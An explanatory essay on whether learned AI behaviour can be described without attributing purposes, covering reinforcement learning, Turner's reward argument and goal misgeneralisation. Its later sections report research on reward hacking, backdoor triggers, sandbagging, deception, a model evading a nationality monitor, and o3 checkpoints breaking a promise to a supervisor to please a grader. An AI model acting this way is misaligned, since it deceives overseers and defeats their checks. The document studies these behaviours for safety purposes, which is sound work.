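# Whether learned behaviour can be described without saying what it is for

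## What is learned, and what "what it is for" can mean

In machine learning, computer systems acquire a behaviour from data instead of having it written out as a program. Engineers set up a system with many adjustable numbers, supply examples or a score, and run a procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs are good enough. The result is a disposition to give certain outputs for certain inputs. People usually describe such dispositions by their purposes: a spam filter is for catching spam, and a chess program moves its rook in order to win. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about whether such a description adds anything to a full account of the inputs and outputs, and what would make one such description right and another wrong. The disagreement is partly verbal, because "what the behaviour is for" has at least four meanings, which can pick out different purposes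 even in very simple cases. The rest is a real disagreement, and it matters to engineers, who see a system behave well on a limited set of inputs and must then judge how it will behave on others.

### How training changes a network

Most current systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers (say, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (a probability for each possible label). Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine which function it is. Training requires a measure of performance. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe this measure as an expression that is large when the system performs poorly and small when it performs well; training then gradually changes the weights to reduce this value. Researchers call such a measure a loss. When higher numbers are better, as with points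 in a game, they call it a reward, and training increases it. The term "training objective" covers both.

The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight w, it computes the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L would change if that weight alone increased slightly. It then replaces each w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats the process with more examples.

In supervised learning, the data contain the correct output for each input. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of AlexNet, a network that classifies images by assigning a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training procedure compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the weights so that the correct category tends to get a higher probability in future. AlexNet's outputs don't affect which image it receives next.

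Reinforcement learning supplies only a score. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the changes in the game score. No one supplied the right joystick move. A move may leave the score unchanged and still be necessary for a high score later, so the learning rule has to pass credit backwards. DQN maintains an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in state s, and after each move the rule shifts that estimate in the direction of

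R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. A high estimate for the new state raises the estimate for the action that led there, even when that action brought no reward.

Whichever method produced it, the finished system has a policy, which maps every possible input to an output or to probabilities over outputs. The word comes from reinforcement learning but fits AlexNet equally well. The training record is the much smaller, finite set of inputs, outputs and feedback that occurred in training. Generalisation is how the trained system behaves on inputs outside that record. Inputs of a kind that training did not contain are "out of distribution".

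Training often happens in stages. Developers of large language models first train a network to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developers of InstructGPT, for example, trained the language model GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning to give replies that users would judge good. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific review, efforts to improve AI capabilities increasingly focus on refinement after the initial training. A single system may therefore have been trained for several objectives.

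### An agent, a lamp and five cells

A small constructed example shows how little of a policy a training record can cover. An agent stands in one of five cells in a row and a lamp stands in another, which makes 20 possible situations. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, but a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. When it reaches the lamp, it earns one point and the round ends. The engineers keep the lamp in cell 5 throughout training, so the agent meets only four situations, one for each of cells 1 to 4, and it learns to move right in all four.

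We can describe what the agent has learned as "moves right" or as "goes to the lamp". The table shows the moves of an agent that goes to the lamp (R for right, L for left). An agent that moves right would have an R in every square.

| | Lamp in 1 | Lamp in 2 | Lamp in 3 | Lamp in 4 | Lamp in 5 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in 1 | – | R | R | R | R |
| Agent in 2 | L | – | R | R | R |
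| Agent in 3 | L | L | – | R | R |
| Agent in 4 | L | L | L | – | R |
| Agent in 5 | L | L | L | L | – |

The two descriptions agree on the four training situations and on six more in which the lamp is to the agent's right. They disagree on the other 10, in which the lamp is to its left. There are many other candidates. A deterministic policy always gives the same output to the same input. It can give either of two outputs for each of the 16 squares outside training, so 2^16 = 65,536 deterministic policies fit the training record perfectly. Most of them have no short description.

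The same arithmetic applies to real networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on functions that take seven binary digits and return one. Such a function has 128 inputs. The networks received the correct answers for 64 of them, which leaves 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, that fit the training data without error. A learner that picked among these at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did better than chance when the target function was simple, because random settings of their weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. Widening the spread of the starting weights weakened this bias, and performance on simple targets fell markedly. The networks did badly on very complex targets with either spread.

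A bias towards simplicity rules out most of the 65,536 policies in the lamp case, but "moves right" and "goes to the lamp" are both simple. Which of them a network learns can depend on something as minor as the format of its input. Suppose a very small network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and moves right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. Its weights and constant start at zero, and gradient descent trains it on the four situations with "right" as the correct answer. If the input is ten on-off digits, five for the agent's cell and five for the lamp's, the weights for "lamp in cell 1" through "lamp in cell 4" stay at zero, because gradient descent changes a weight only when its input is on. The constant and the weights for the agent's first four cells go up, so the total is positive in all 16 new situations and the network moves right.

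Now suppose the input is a single number, the lamp's cell minus the agent's. In training this number ranges from 1 to 4. Each example adds one to four times as much to the weight as to the constant, so once training has covered all four situations, the weight is larger than the constant and stays larger. A negative input then gives a negative total, and the network goes to the lamp in all 20 situations. The engineers used the same four training situations, objective and learning rule in both cases, but the resulting policies differ in 10 of the 20 situations.

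### Four senses of purpose

Suppose the engineers want an agent that will walk to the lamp, wherever it stands, and change the bulb. The designer's purpose is what the people who train the system want it to do, in this case changing the bulb. The training objective only gives a point for arrival, which an agent could collect while knocking the lamp over. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents this difference with two functions, r* for the designer's preferences between outcomes and r̂ for the proxy reward that the agent optimises in practice. When the two differ, the result may be what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing video game that looped endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because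 this earned more points than finishing the race.

Training objectives are also ambiguous. If the engineers had given the point for reaching cell 5 and ignored the lamp, every score in the training record would have been the same. An objective assigns values to situations that never came up in training, but those values cannot have influenced the weights.

An internal goal is an outcome that a system represents inside itself and uses to choose its outputs. Two agents might both go to the lamp in all 20 situations, one by looking up its move in a table of 20 entries, the other by registering where the lamp is, working out where each possible move would put it, and taking the move that ends nearer the lamp. Their policies are identical, but only the second agent has an internal goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues,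 2019) draws a similar distinction with a stricter test. It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system searches through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system meets this test, because the test concerns internal structure. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it does no searching, even though a person designed it to keep water in the bottle.

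A system can also have an internal goal that differs from its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors, or it might reliably go to the red objects. Researchers now call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent behaviour on new inputs that serves a goal other than the one intended. DeepMind (2022) points out that this can occur even when the specification used in training was correct, which distinguishes it from specification gaming.

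However, talk of goals in this literature does not always mean internal goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk as one of policies that behave "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal", which makes no claim about what goes on inside. The goal may be only an attributed goal, one that an observer assigns to a system because it accounts for the system's behaviour. The agent with the 20-entry table has no internal goal, but "reach the lamp" accounts for every move it makes. If an agent always moves right, one observer might attribute to it the goal of reaching the right-hand wall and another might see only a fixed habit, but both would predict the same moves.

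Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the base objective, the internal goal of an optimiser that training produces the mesa-objective, and the attributed goal the behavioural objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly distinguish behavioural research methods, which estimate from observed behaviour whether a system is directed at a goal, from mechanistic ones, which look for goals in its internal states. There is no agreed definition of a goal for either kind of method to use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, treats as still pending a definition precise enough to measure an AI system's goals or establish that it has none.

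### Three questions and three views

Arguments about what a behaviour is for often mix up three questions: what caused the system to learn it, what describes it completely, and what predicts it with little information. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen similarly separated questions about animal behaviour, asking about its function, its evolution, its mechanism and its development in the individual. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates his questions for AI. It puts training data and engineering methods under development, and the purpose a machine serves or its consequences under function.

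In the lamp case, the causes of the behaviour include the points, the position of the lamp in training, the format of the input and the starting weights. The complete description is the table of 20 moves, whatever caused them. A rule that is short enough to remember can also be useful for prediction, even if it is not completely accurate. Suppose an agent always goes to the lamp, except that it moves right when it is in cell 3 and the lamp is in cell 1. "Goes to the lamp" is then false as a complete description, but it correctly predicts 19 of the 20 moves. Nobody could write out the full table for a system that takes photographs or paragraphs as input, so anyone who wants to anticipate what the system will do needs a shorter rule and has to accept some errors.

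The same policy can have different causes. Butlin considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy the moves of a reinforcement learning system. The original learned its moves because they led to later reward, whereas the copy learned them because they matched the labels, and its training took no account of whether they led to reward. Butlin concludes that the original is an agent with goals and the copy is not, even if both are now disposed to make the same moves. This difference is not needed to predict the next move.

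*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models under different objectives and compared each learned policy with four candidate decision rules on a shared set of test cases. Models rewarded for the final outcome came closest to a rule that plans through the remaining steps, while models rewarded for each step's progress came closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. The training objective clearly affected the policy. But the description "plans ahead" is based on the measured distances between the learned policies and the candidate rules, and a researcher could have taken the same measurements without knowing which objective produced which model. The closest of the four rules may still be an incomplete description.

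Three views differ on what the purpose of a learned behaviour is. The first holds that the policy is all there is to describe, and that reward matters only as part of the process that changed the weights. On this view, naming a purpose adds no fact about what the system will do. The second, which Butlin adapts from the philosophy of biology, is historical. It holds that a learned behaviour is for whatever effect led training to keep it, called its selected-effect function, so two systems with the same policy can differ in what their behaviour is for. The third, close to the one Rajcic and Søgaard defend, holds that purposes are attributed goals, which observers assign because they make a system easier to predict. These goals reflect how well an observer's model fits the system.

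## The view that the input-output mapping is a complete description

On this view, a description of learned behaviour can leave out purposes because the policy already covers every possible input. If the system has a memory, we can count everything it has received so far as part of the input. Someone who had the policy could then look up what the system would do in any situation. Suppose a second person has the same policy and also believes that the behaviour is for something, such as reaching the lamp in the five-cell example. Any prediction the second person draws from this belief is either one the first person could already make or one that conflicts with the policy and is therefore wrong.

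People who take this view can accept that behaviours have causes and that networks have internal structure, but they deny that either belongs in a description of the behaviour. They still need an account of reward, because reinforcement learning looks like an obvious place to find a purpose. Engineers write down a quantity and training produces a system that gets a lot of it, so the system seems to be trying to get it. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is a much-discussed argument against that inference.

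### Where reward enters the update

Turner's argument applies most directly to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's action probabilities directly. The simplest is REINFORCE. Let π_θ(a | s) be the probability that a network with weights θ gives to action a in situation s. The network picks an action at random according to these probabilities and receives a reward R. The training procedure then changes the weights by

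Δθ = η R ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s),

where η is again the step size and the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) lists, for each weight, the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. Moving the weights in this direction makes the same action more likely in the same situation, and usually in similar ones. R is a single number that scales the move. A reward of 2 shifts the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves them where they are, and a negative reward pushes them the other way. Reward appears nowhere else. It is not one of the quantities from which π_θ computes its output, so after training the network runs without it.

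In a task with many steps, R stands for the total reward that follows the action. PPO, a later method that developers have used to fine-tune language models, replaces R with the "advantage", the amount by which the result beat an estimate of the usual result. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), a retreat memo, Turner describes reward as roughly a learning rate for each data point, and notes that, strictly, the advantage plays this part.

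A network choosing between two arms of a machine shows the consequence. It has a single weight θ and chooses the left arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise the right. The left arm gives a reward R of 1 and the right arm gives 0. θ starts at 0, so both arms are equally likely, and the learning rate η is 1. The gradient of log p is 1 − p, so the first choice of left raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62. The second raises p to 0.71. Choosing right changes nothing, because R is 0. After about a hundred choices of left, p is 0.99.

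The engineers now stop training and swap the payouts. Nothing in the formula for p refers to payouts, so the network goes on choosing left 99 times in 100 and earns almost nothing. If the engineers start training again, the network is slow to recover. Left now pays 0, so the weight stays the same until the network chooses right. That takes about a hundred rounds on average, and the first success only lowers p to 0.97. (An update that used the advantage would also change the weight when a payout was lower than expected, so the habit would fade sooner.) The old payouts explain why the network chooses left. Saying "it wants reward" doesn't help predict its next choice, and after the swap it predicts the wrong arm.

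Textbooks still have a good reason to describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward. If we average the REINFORCE update over the actions the network might take, we get η Σ π_θ(a | s) R(a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s). Since π∇log π equals ∇π, this is η times the gradient of Σ π_θ(a | s) R(a), the expected reward. So training pushes expected reward upwards, on average. It doesn't follow that the trained network computes expected reward, or that it would respond if the rewards changed.

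### Turner's two claims

Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward as their main aim. Turner also concludes that a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement that strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, whereas engineers tend to read it as a statement of how good each outcome is.

Turner's main illustration is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain's learning process strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Few of these thoughts are about reward. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have been strengthened instead, and they might in time come to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason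 to expect it by default. Similarly, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, this reinforces the robot's rubbish-related computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reinforcement, but it has no history of acting to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why it would try to seize the button.

Turner argues that training can select for agents with high reward without producing agents that seek it, just as natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. He points out that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reward-seekers, goal-seekers and red-seekers equally.

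Some reinforcement learning methods are guaranteed to converge on the policy with the most reward, but only under demanding conditions. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding states to their neighbours. If drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent following the table would eventually go there. Turner replies that real agents never visit most states, and would soon destroy themselves if they tried every action even once.

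Turner himself says that these arguments leave room for reward-seeking agents. They also support the purpose-free view less than they may seem to. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition describes a policy and doesn't require the agent to represent reward internally, which fits the view that a policy is a complete description. But he also expects training to produce agents that care about rubbish being in bins, which is a claim about internal goals. His argument blocks the inference from "reward shaped this behaviour" to "this behaviour is for getting reward", but it doesn't show that the behaviour has no purpose.

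### Systems that may pursue reward after all

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. A model-free method learns what to do without learning to predict the results of its actions. A model-based system predicts these results and can choose the action with the best one. If it predicts reward and picks actions accordingly, reward is its target by construction, and it can switch arms as soon as it learns that the payouts have changed. Turner accepts that AIXI, a mathematically idealised agent that chooses actions to maximise expected reward, is a reward maximiser, but he doubts that any real system approaches it. DQN, the Atari-playing network, is an intermediate case because it is model-free but acts on estimates of future reward. With its weights frozen after a swap, it too would keep choosing left, because its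 estimates would still reflect the old payouts.

Restricting the prediction to model-free methods does not fully protect it, because a model-free method can produce a policy that follows reward. Suppose the engineers train a new network with REINFORCE on the two arms, swap the payouts from time to time during training, and include the network's past choices and payouts in its input. The policy that earns most is to stay with an arm while it pays and change when it stops. If the arms pay only some of the time, the best policy waits for several failures before changing. A network that has learned this will switch to the other arm when the payouts are swapped, even with its weights frozen. The same learning rule produced the earlier network that kept choosing the old arm, and the difference comes from the input and the variety of training. Supporters of the purpose-free view can still describe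 the new network as a mapping from histories of choices and payouts to new choices, but "it goes where the reward is" is now an accurate summary of that mapping.

Critics also question how often reward and the intended task coincide. Training favours neither a system that seeks reward nor one that tries to complete the task, but only while the two act alike. Each time a grader mistakenly rewards something other than the task, a system that anticipates the grader gets more reinforcement than one that does the job. Language models are also trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so computations about reward are already there to strengthen. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws his earlier argument that such computations would come too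 late in training to matter, and calls reward optimisation more likely than he had thought. He still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He considers the cheating seen in current models, such as writing the expected answers to tests into a program, to be specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had been led step by step towards altering its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One commenter on the essay proposed a middle position, in which models like OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task, but what counts as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend.

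*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tested checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's described the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later found that it could not finish the task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint,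 the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is substantial evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it has read about its grader. It doesn't quite match the test in Turner's definition, because in the condition with more broken promises the model gave up honesty but still got reward by completing the task. A transcript in the same study comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues call their transcripts cherry-picked, and a single reply does not establish a reliable preference. None of this refutes Turner's claim that reward is not the target by definition, but his prediction about which systems will pursue reward is now an open empirical question, at least for language models.

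### Asking how a model generalises

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have built a generalisation-focused approach on much the same basis. They ask, without referring to any goal the model has, whether the model behaves well on the inputs it meets in training and whether it behaves acceptably, above all without disasters, on every other input. The older, objective-focused approach divides the problem into choosing the right training objective and making sure that the trained system's own goal matches it.

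One argument for describing a system by its input-output mapping rather than by a goal is that engineers can check behaviour in training, whereas nobody can check a training objective against every conceivable situation. A second argument is that we can define a goal that any system pursues perfectly, by giving one point for each output it in fact gives and none for any other. Writing this goal down would require the whole policy, so the goal only restates the policy. To state a shorter and more informative goal, we have to treat some of the system's outputs as mistakes, and then decide which are mistakes and which reveal an unusual preference. Capable systems may also turn out to run on a large collection of rules of thumb that worked in training, in which case no short statement of a goal would predict their behaviour well.

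Supporters of this approach still talk about goals where doing so helps to predict behaviour on new inputs. It also helps them distinguish clumsiness in a new setting from goal misgeneralisation, which is hard to do without mentioning goals. A robot that drops everything in an unfamiliar kitchen is clumsy, while one that deftly puts the cutlery in the bin has kept its skill but uses it for the wrong goal. There is no sharp line between the two, since we could describe the first robot as skilfully pursuing the goal of dropping things. But a skilful system can do more harm, so engineers have a reason to want the distinction even if they regard goals as only a convenient way to describe behaviour.

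### The mapping is too large to write down

The claim that a policy answers every question assumes that someone could have the policy, but nobody could have a language model's policy as a table. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A tester who had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a table. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, observe that a table of all GPT-3's outputs would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

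A network's weights, together with the rules for combining them, determine its output for every prompt, and they fit on a few disks. They therefore give an exact, finite description of the policy that mentions no purpose. For most questions, however, we can use this description only by running it, one prompt at a time. That is enough to find out how the model will answer a particular prompt. But an engineer usually wants to know something about a whole class of prompts, such as whether any stranger could talk the model into revealing a password, and running the model on a sample leaves nearly all of them untested. To predict what the model will do on the rest, the engineer needs a shorter rule, which may be wrong.

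The objection therefore shows that a complete description isn't all anyone needs, but not that the shorter description must mention a purpose. "Moves right" is as short as "goes to the lamp" and mentions no purpose. Smith and colleagues give an example from chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. An opponent who notices the pattern can prepare for it, even though the search produced each move separately and nothing inside the program need correspond to "discovered attack". The pattern is a useful compression that assigns the program no aim. Whether rules that mention goals predict a given system better than rules that don't has to be tested case by case.

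A compressed description can also leave out behaviour that matters a great deal for safety. The same paper discusses models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. "Gives helpful answers" correctly predicts what such a model does on almost every possible prompt, but it fails on prompts containing the phrase, which are the cases readers most need to know about. The full policy has no such gaps, which is one reason to keep it as the standard for a correct description even though nobody can write it out.

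### Deception, sandbagging and other labels with a purpose in them

Another objection is that some of the behaviours people most want to describe are defined partly by their purpose. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to bring about some outcome. Sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose. A record of inputs and outputs contains false statements and low scores, but it does not show whether they were deliberate. A false statement may be a mistake, and a low score may reflect a lack of ability.

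Following earlier work on animals, the paper separates several levels of deception. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will think, and would play differently against someone likely to see through it. In a similar case from machine learning, researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think this model is more likely to be executing a trained response than trying to make Alice believe anything.

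Many cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide information, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Either would produce the same summaries. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it.

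They give several reasons why such questions are harder for language models than for animals. We usually infer an agent's beliefs from its actions and goals, or infer its goals from its actions and beliefs. We can guess an animal's goals well, since most of what animals do serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. We have no comparable list for a language model. "Reduce the training loss" is a candidate, but they consider it as remote from anything the model might represent as genetic fitness is from an animal's thoughts. So both the goals and the beliefs are unknown, and many combinations of the two fit the same text.

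A model's beliefs also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise, and they concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false but honest. When another prompt cast it as a secret service agent questioned by the President about a breach, it assured him that the documents were secure and added stage directions about its posture, which looks more like fiction than lying. We can compare a person's words with their actions, but a chatbot's only actions in conversation are its statements. We can only compare those statements with each other, and there is no obvious way to tell which reflects its belief.

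A model's outputs can mislead. In one exchange, a user told the open model Gemma that correctly answering a multiple-choice question about viruses would help to build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter. Someone who scored only the letter could class this as deception, since the model had an apparent motive for misleading the user. But Gemma often went on to explain that it had answered wrongly on purpose to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal.

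### Replacing the labels with conditional statements

Defenders of the purpose-free view can reply that each of these distinctions is already a distinction between policies. The Alice model gives a wrong answer whether or not Alice has just said that she is holding the answer sheet, while a model that was trying to mislead her would have some reason to change its approach. We could also replace "the model sandbags" with the statement that it answers fewer questions correctly if the prompt mentions that a high score will lead to restrictions than if the same questions come without that remark. Every such statement concerns outputs on stated inputs, so a complete policy determines whether it is true. Smith and colleagues recommend tests of this kind for telling reflexes from strategies. They also accept that talk of beliefs and goals is ultimately grounded in behaviour, because it predicts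 what a system would do in other circumstances. They consider dropping the labels and measuring only behaviour, for instance whether a model acts differently when a prompt makes it more obvious that it is being tested. They write that this might work well in practice, although the result would not strictly be a deception detector.

Højmark and colleagues have carried out a replacement of this sort for "reward-seeking". In their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define a grader gap for a feature f of the output:

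rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

The first term is how often the output has feature f after the model has read that the grader prefers f and the developer prefers its opposite. The second is how often it has f after the model has read the reverse. When f is breaking the promise in order to finish the task, the gap between the two terms was 87 − 9 = 78 percentage points for the late checkpoint of o3 and 40 − 24 = 16 for the early one. The measure distinguishes a general disposition to do what graders want from a narrow trick, such as marking every difficult test as "skip", which can earn undeserved reward without any sensitivity to graders' preferences. As a check, the researchers applied the measure to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap on a neutral matter of coding style was 86 points,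 against 33 for the unmodified model.

Replacing "deceives" with a list of conditionals loses information, because the list contains only the tests that someone has thought of. "Deceives" covers an open-ended range of situations, and someone who suspects deception knows to check what the model does when the listener is suspicious, or when an honest answer would serve it just as well. The label also affects what engineers should do about a bad result. Smith and colleagues note that they can measure a chatbot's flattery and probably reduce it with ordinary further training. A model that was strategically deceiving them might adapt to the measurement. The two models could have the same scores on every test so far but require different precautions, and a report that listed only the scores would omit this difference.

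The grader gap also does not show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds nearby possibilities, such as a model that wants to be deployed whatever its reward. These models might act alike under supervision and differ once supervision no longer constrained them. In principle, the input-output mapping would capture that difference, because it includes responses to inputs from unsupervised settings. In practice, testers have trouble producing those inputs, because a capable model may recognise the test. Some models in the study sided with the user over the grader and said they did so because graders would reward it.

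That is why the researchers fine-tuned the models instead of describing the grader in a prompt, and fine-tuning raises a problem for the claim that a policy is a complete description. The two rates in the grader gap come from two fine-tuned copies, each with a new policy. The original policy gives the model's output for every input, but it doesn't determine what the model would do after further training. For example, suppose a second network for the two-armed machine chooses left with probability 1/(1 + e^−2φ), and its one weight φ starts at 0. It begins with even odds, like the first network, so the two have the same policy. If each chooses left once, receives a reward of 1 and makes the same REINFORCE update with η = 1, the first network then chooses left with probability 0.62 and the second with probability 0.88. To predict that difference, an engineer would need to know how each network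 computes its output, and knowing that both were "for" choosing the better arm would not help.

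## The view that learned behaviour is defined by what it was reinforced for

A policy lists what a system would do in every situation, but it doesn't mark any of the outputs as mistakes. If an image classifier labels a panda as a football, its policy lists that label in the same way as the correct ones. Anyone who uses the classifier would expect a description of it to include this error. On the historical view, training provides the standard for what counts as a mistake. Training keeps some ways of responding and changes others because of their effects, and on this view a behaviour is for the effect that led training to keep it. A description that omits this effect therefore leaves out what the behaviour is supposed to achieve.

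### Movements and their consequences

Researchers who studied animals had to decide early on what counts as one behaviour. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, an article in *American Scientist*, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner describes connecting a key to a food tray, so that when a hungry pigeon pecked the key, it could eat grain for about four seconds. A single delivery of food straight after a peck made the pigeon peck more often. The pecks differed in angle and force, but all of them produced food.

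Skinner used the term "operant" for a class of responses on which a reinforcer depends. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpts from *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he thought the important fact about an operant was its probability, not its "topography", the form of the movement. A rat that pushes down a lever with its left paw, its right paw or its nose performs the same operant each time.

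Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in relation to the environment a species has adapted to, draw a similar distinction. Robert Hinde separated descriptions of behaviour by the strength and pattern of muscle contractions from descriptions by consequences. We can say that a dove beats its wings, which describes a movement, or that it leaves the branch, which describes a consequence. If we call the same event "escape flying", we imply that the dove wanted to get away from something. Skinner was wary of implying purpose in this way. In another passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he remarks that saying a rat "uses a lever to obtain food" has "purposive overtones".

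When a rat presses a lever, the lever goes down, the rat's shadow moves across the floor, a pellet drops, and the rattle of the pellet may alert a rat in the next cage. An observer can record all of these consequences without guessing what the rat wants or saying what the behaviour is for. But the list of consequences has no natural end, and "lever-pressing" refers to only one of them. Skinner's definition bases that choice on reinforcement, because the food depended on the lever going down and not on the shadow moving. The philosopher Ruth Millikan concludes that behavioural scientists have no neutral description of behaviour to start from, because deciding which events to explain already involves deciding which effects matter.

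Her argument also applies to the claim that a policy is a complete description. A computer running a classifier produces heat as well as probabilities, but the input-output mapping leaves out the heat. A supporter of the historical view can say that we count the probabilities as the output because training compared them with the labels. We also group a language model's outputs. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings, but in most situations they are the same answer. Defenders of the purpose-free view can reply that engineers choose which effects to record, including heat if it interests them, and can write down a complete mapping for those effects without knowing any history. This reply works less well for the grouping, because a list of strings doesn't determine which differences between them matter.

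Skinner's definition also has problems. *Response Classes* asks where such a class exists, given that an animal produces one response at a time and never repeats it exactly. For a trained system, we can answer that the class consists of all the possible outputs that the scoring rule would treat alike, whether or not they ever occur. *Operants* raises the more serious objection that the definition is too narrow for Skinner's own accounts of extinction, superstition and the transfer of learning. In his superstition experiment, Skinner gave pigeons food at fixed intervals whatever they did. Some birds came to repeat a movement they had happened to be making when the food arrived, such as turning in circles. The food reinforced the turning even though turning did nothing to produce it.

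A behaviour was reinforced for an effect only if it helped to bring that effect about, not merely because the effect came after it. Reinforcement learning can also produce superstitions. In a task with many steps, REINFORCE makes every action that came before a reward more likely, including useless ones. These accidental increases tend to cancel out over many runs, but after a few runs a network may have acquired useless habits.

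### Selected-effect and causal-role functions

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have them. Christopher Boorse objected with an example that Butlin repeats, in which a gas hose leaks and the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose. The leak is still there because it poisons repairers, but it's odd to say that this is its function.

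Selected-effect theories avoid this result by requiring a process of selection, which produces variations and keeps the successful ones. A leak that happens to last hasn't gone through such a process. Millikan's example is the reflex that makes us blink when something approaches the eye. Its "proper function" is to keep foreign objects out, because its success in doing so explains why the genes behind it kept being copied. This doesn't require the eye or its owner to want anything, and the reflex has this function even when it fails.

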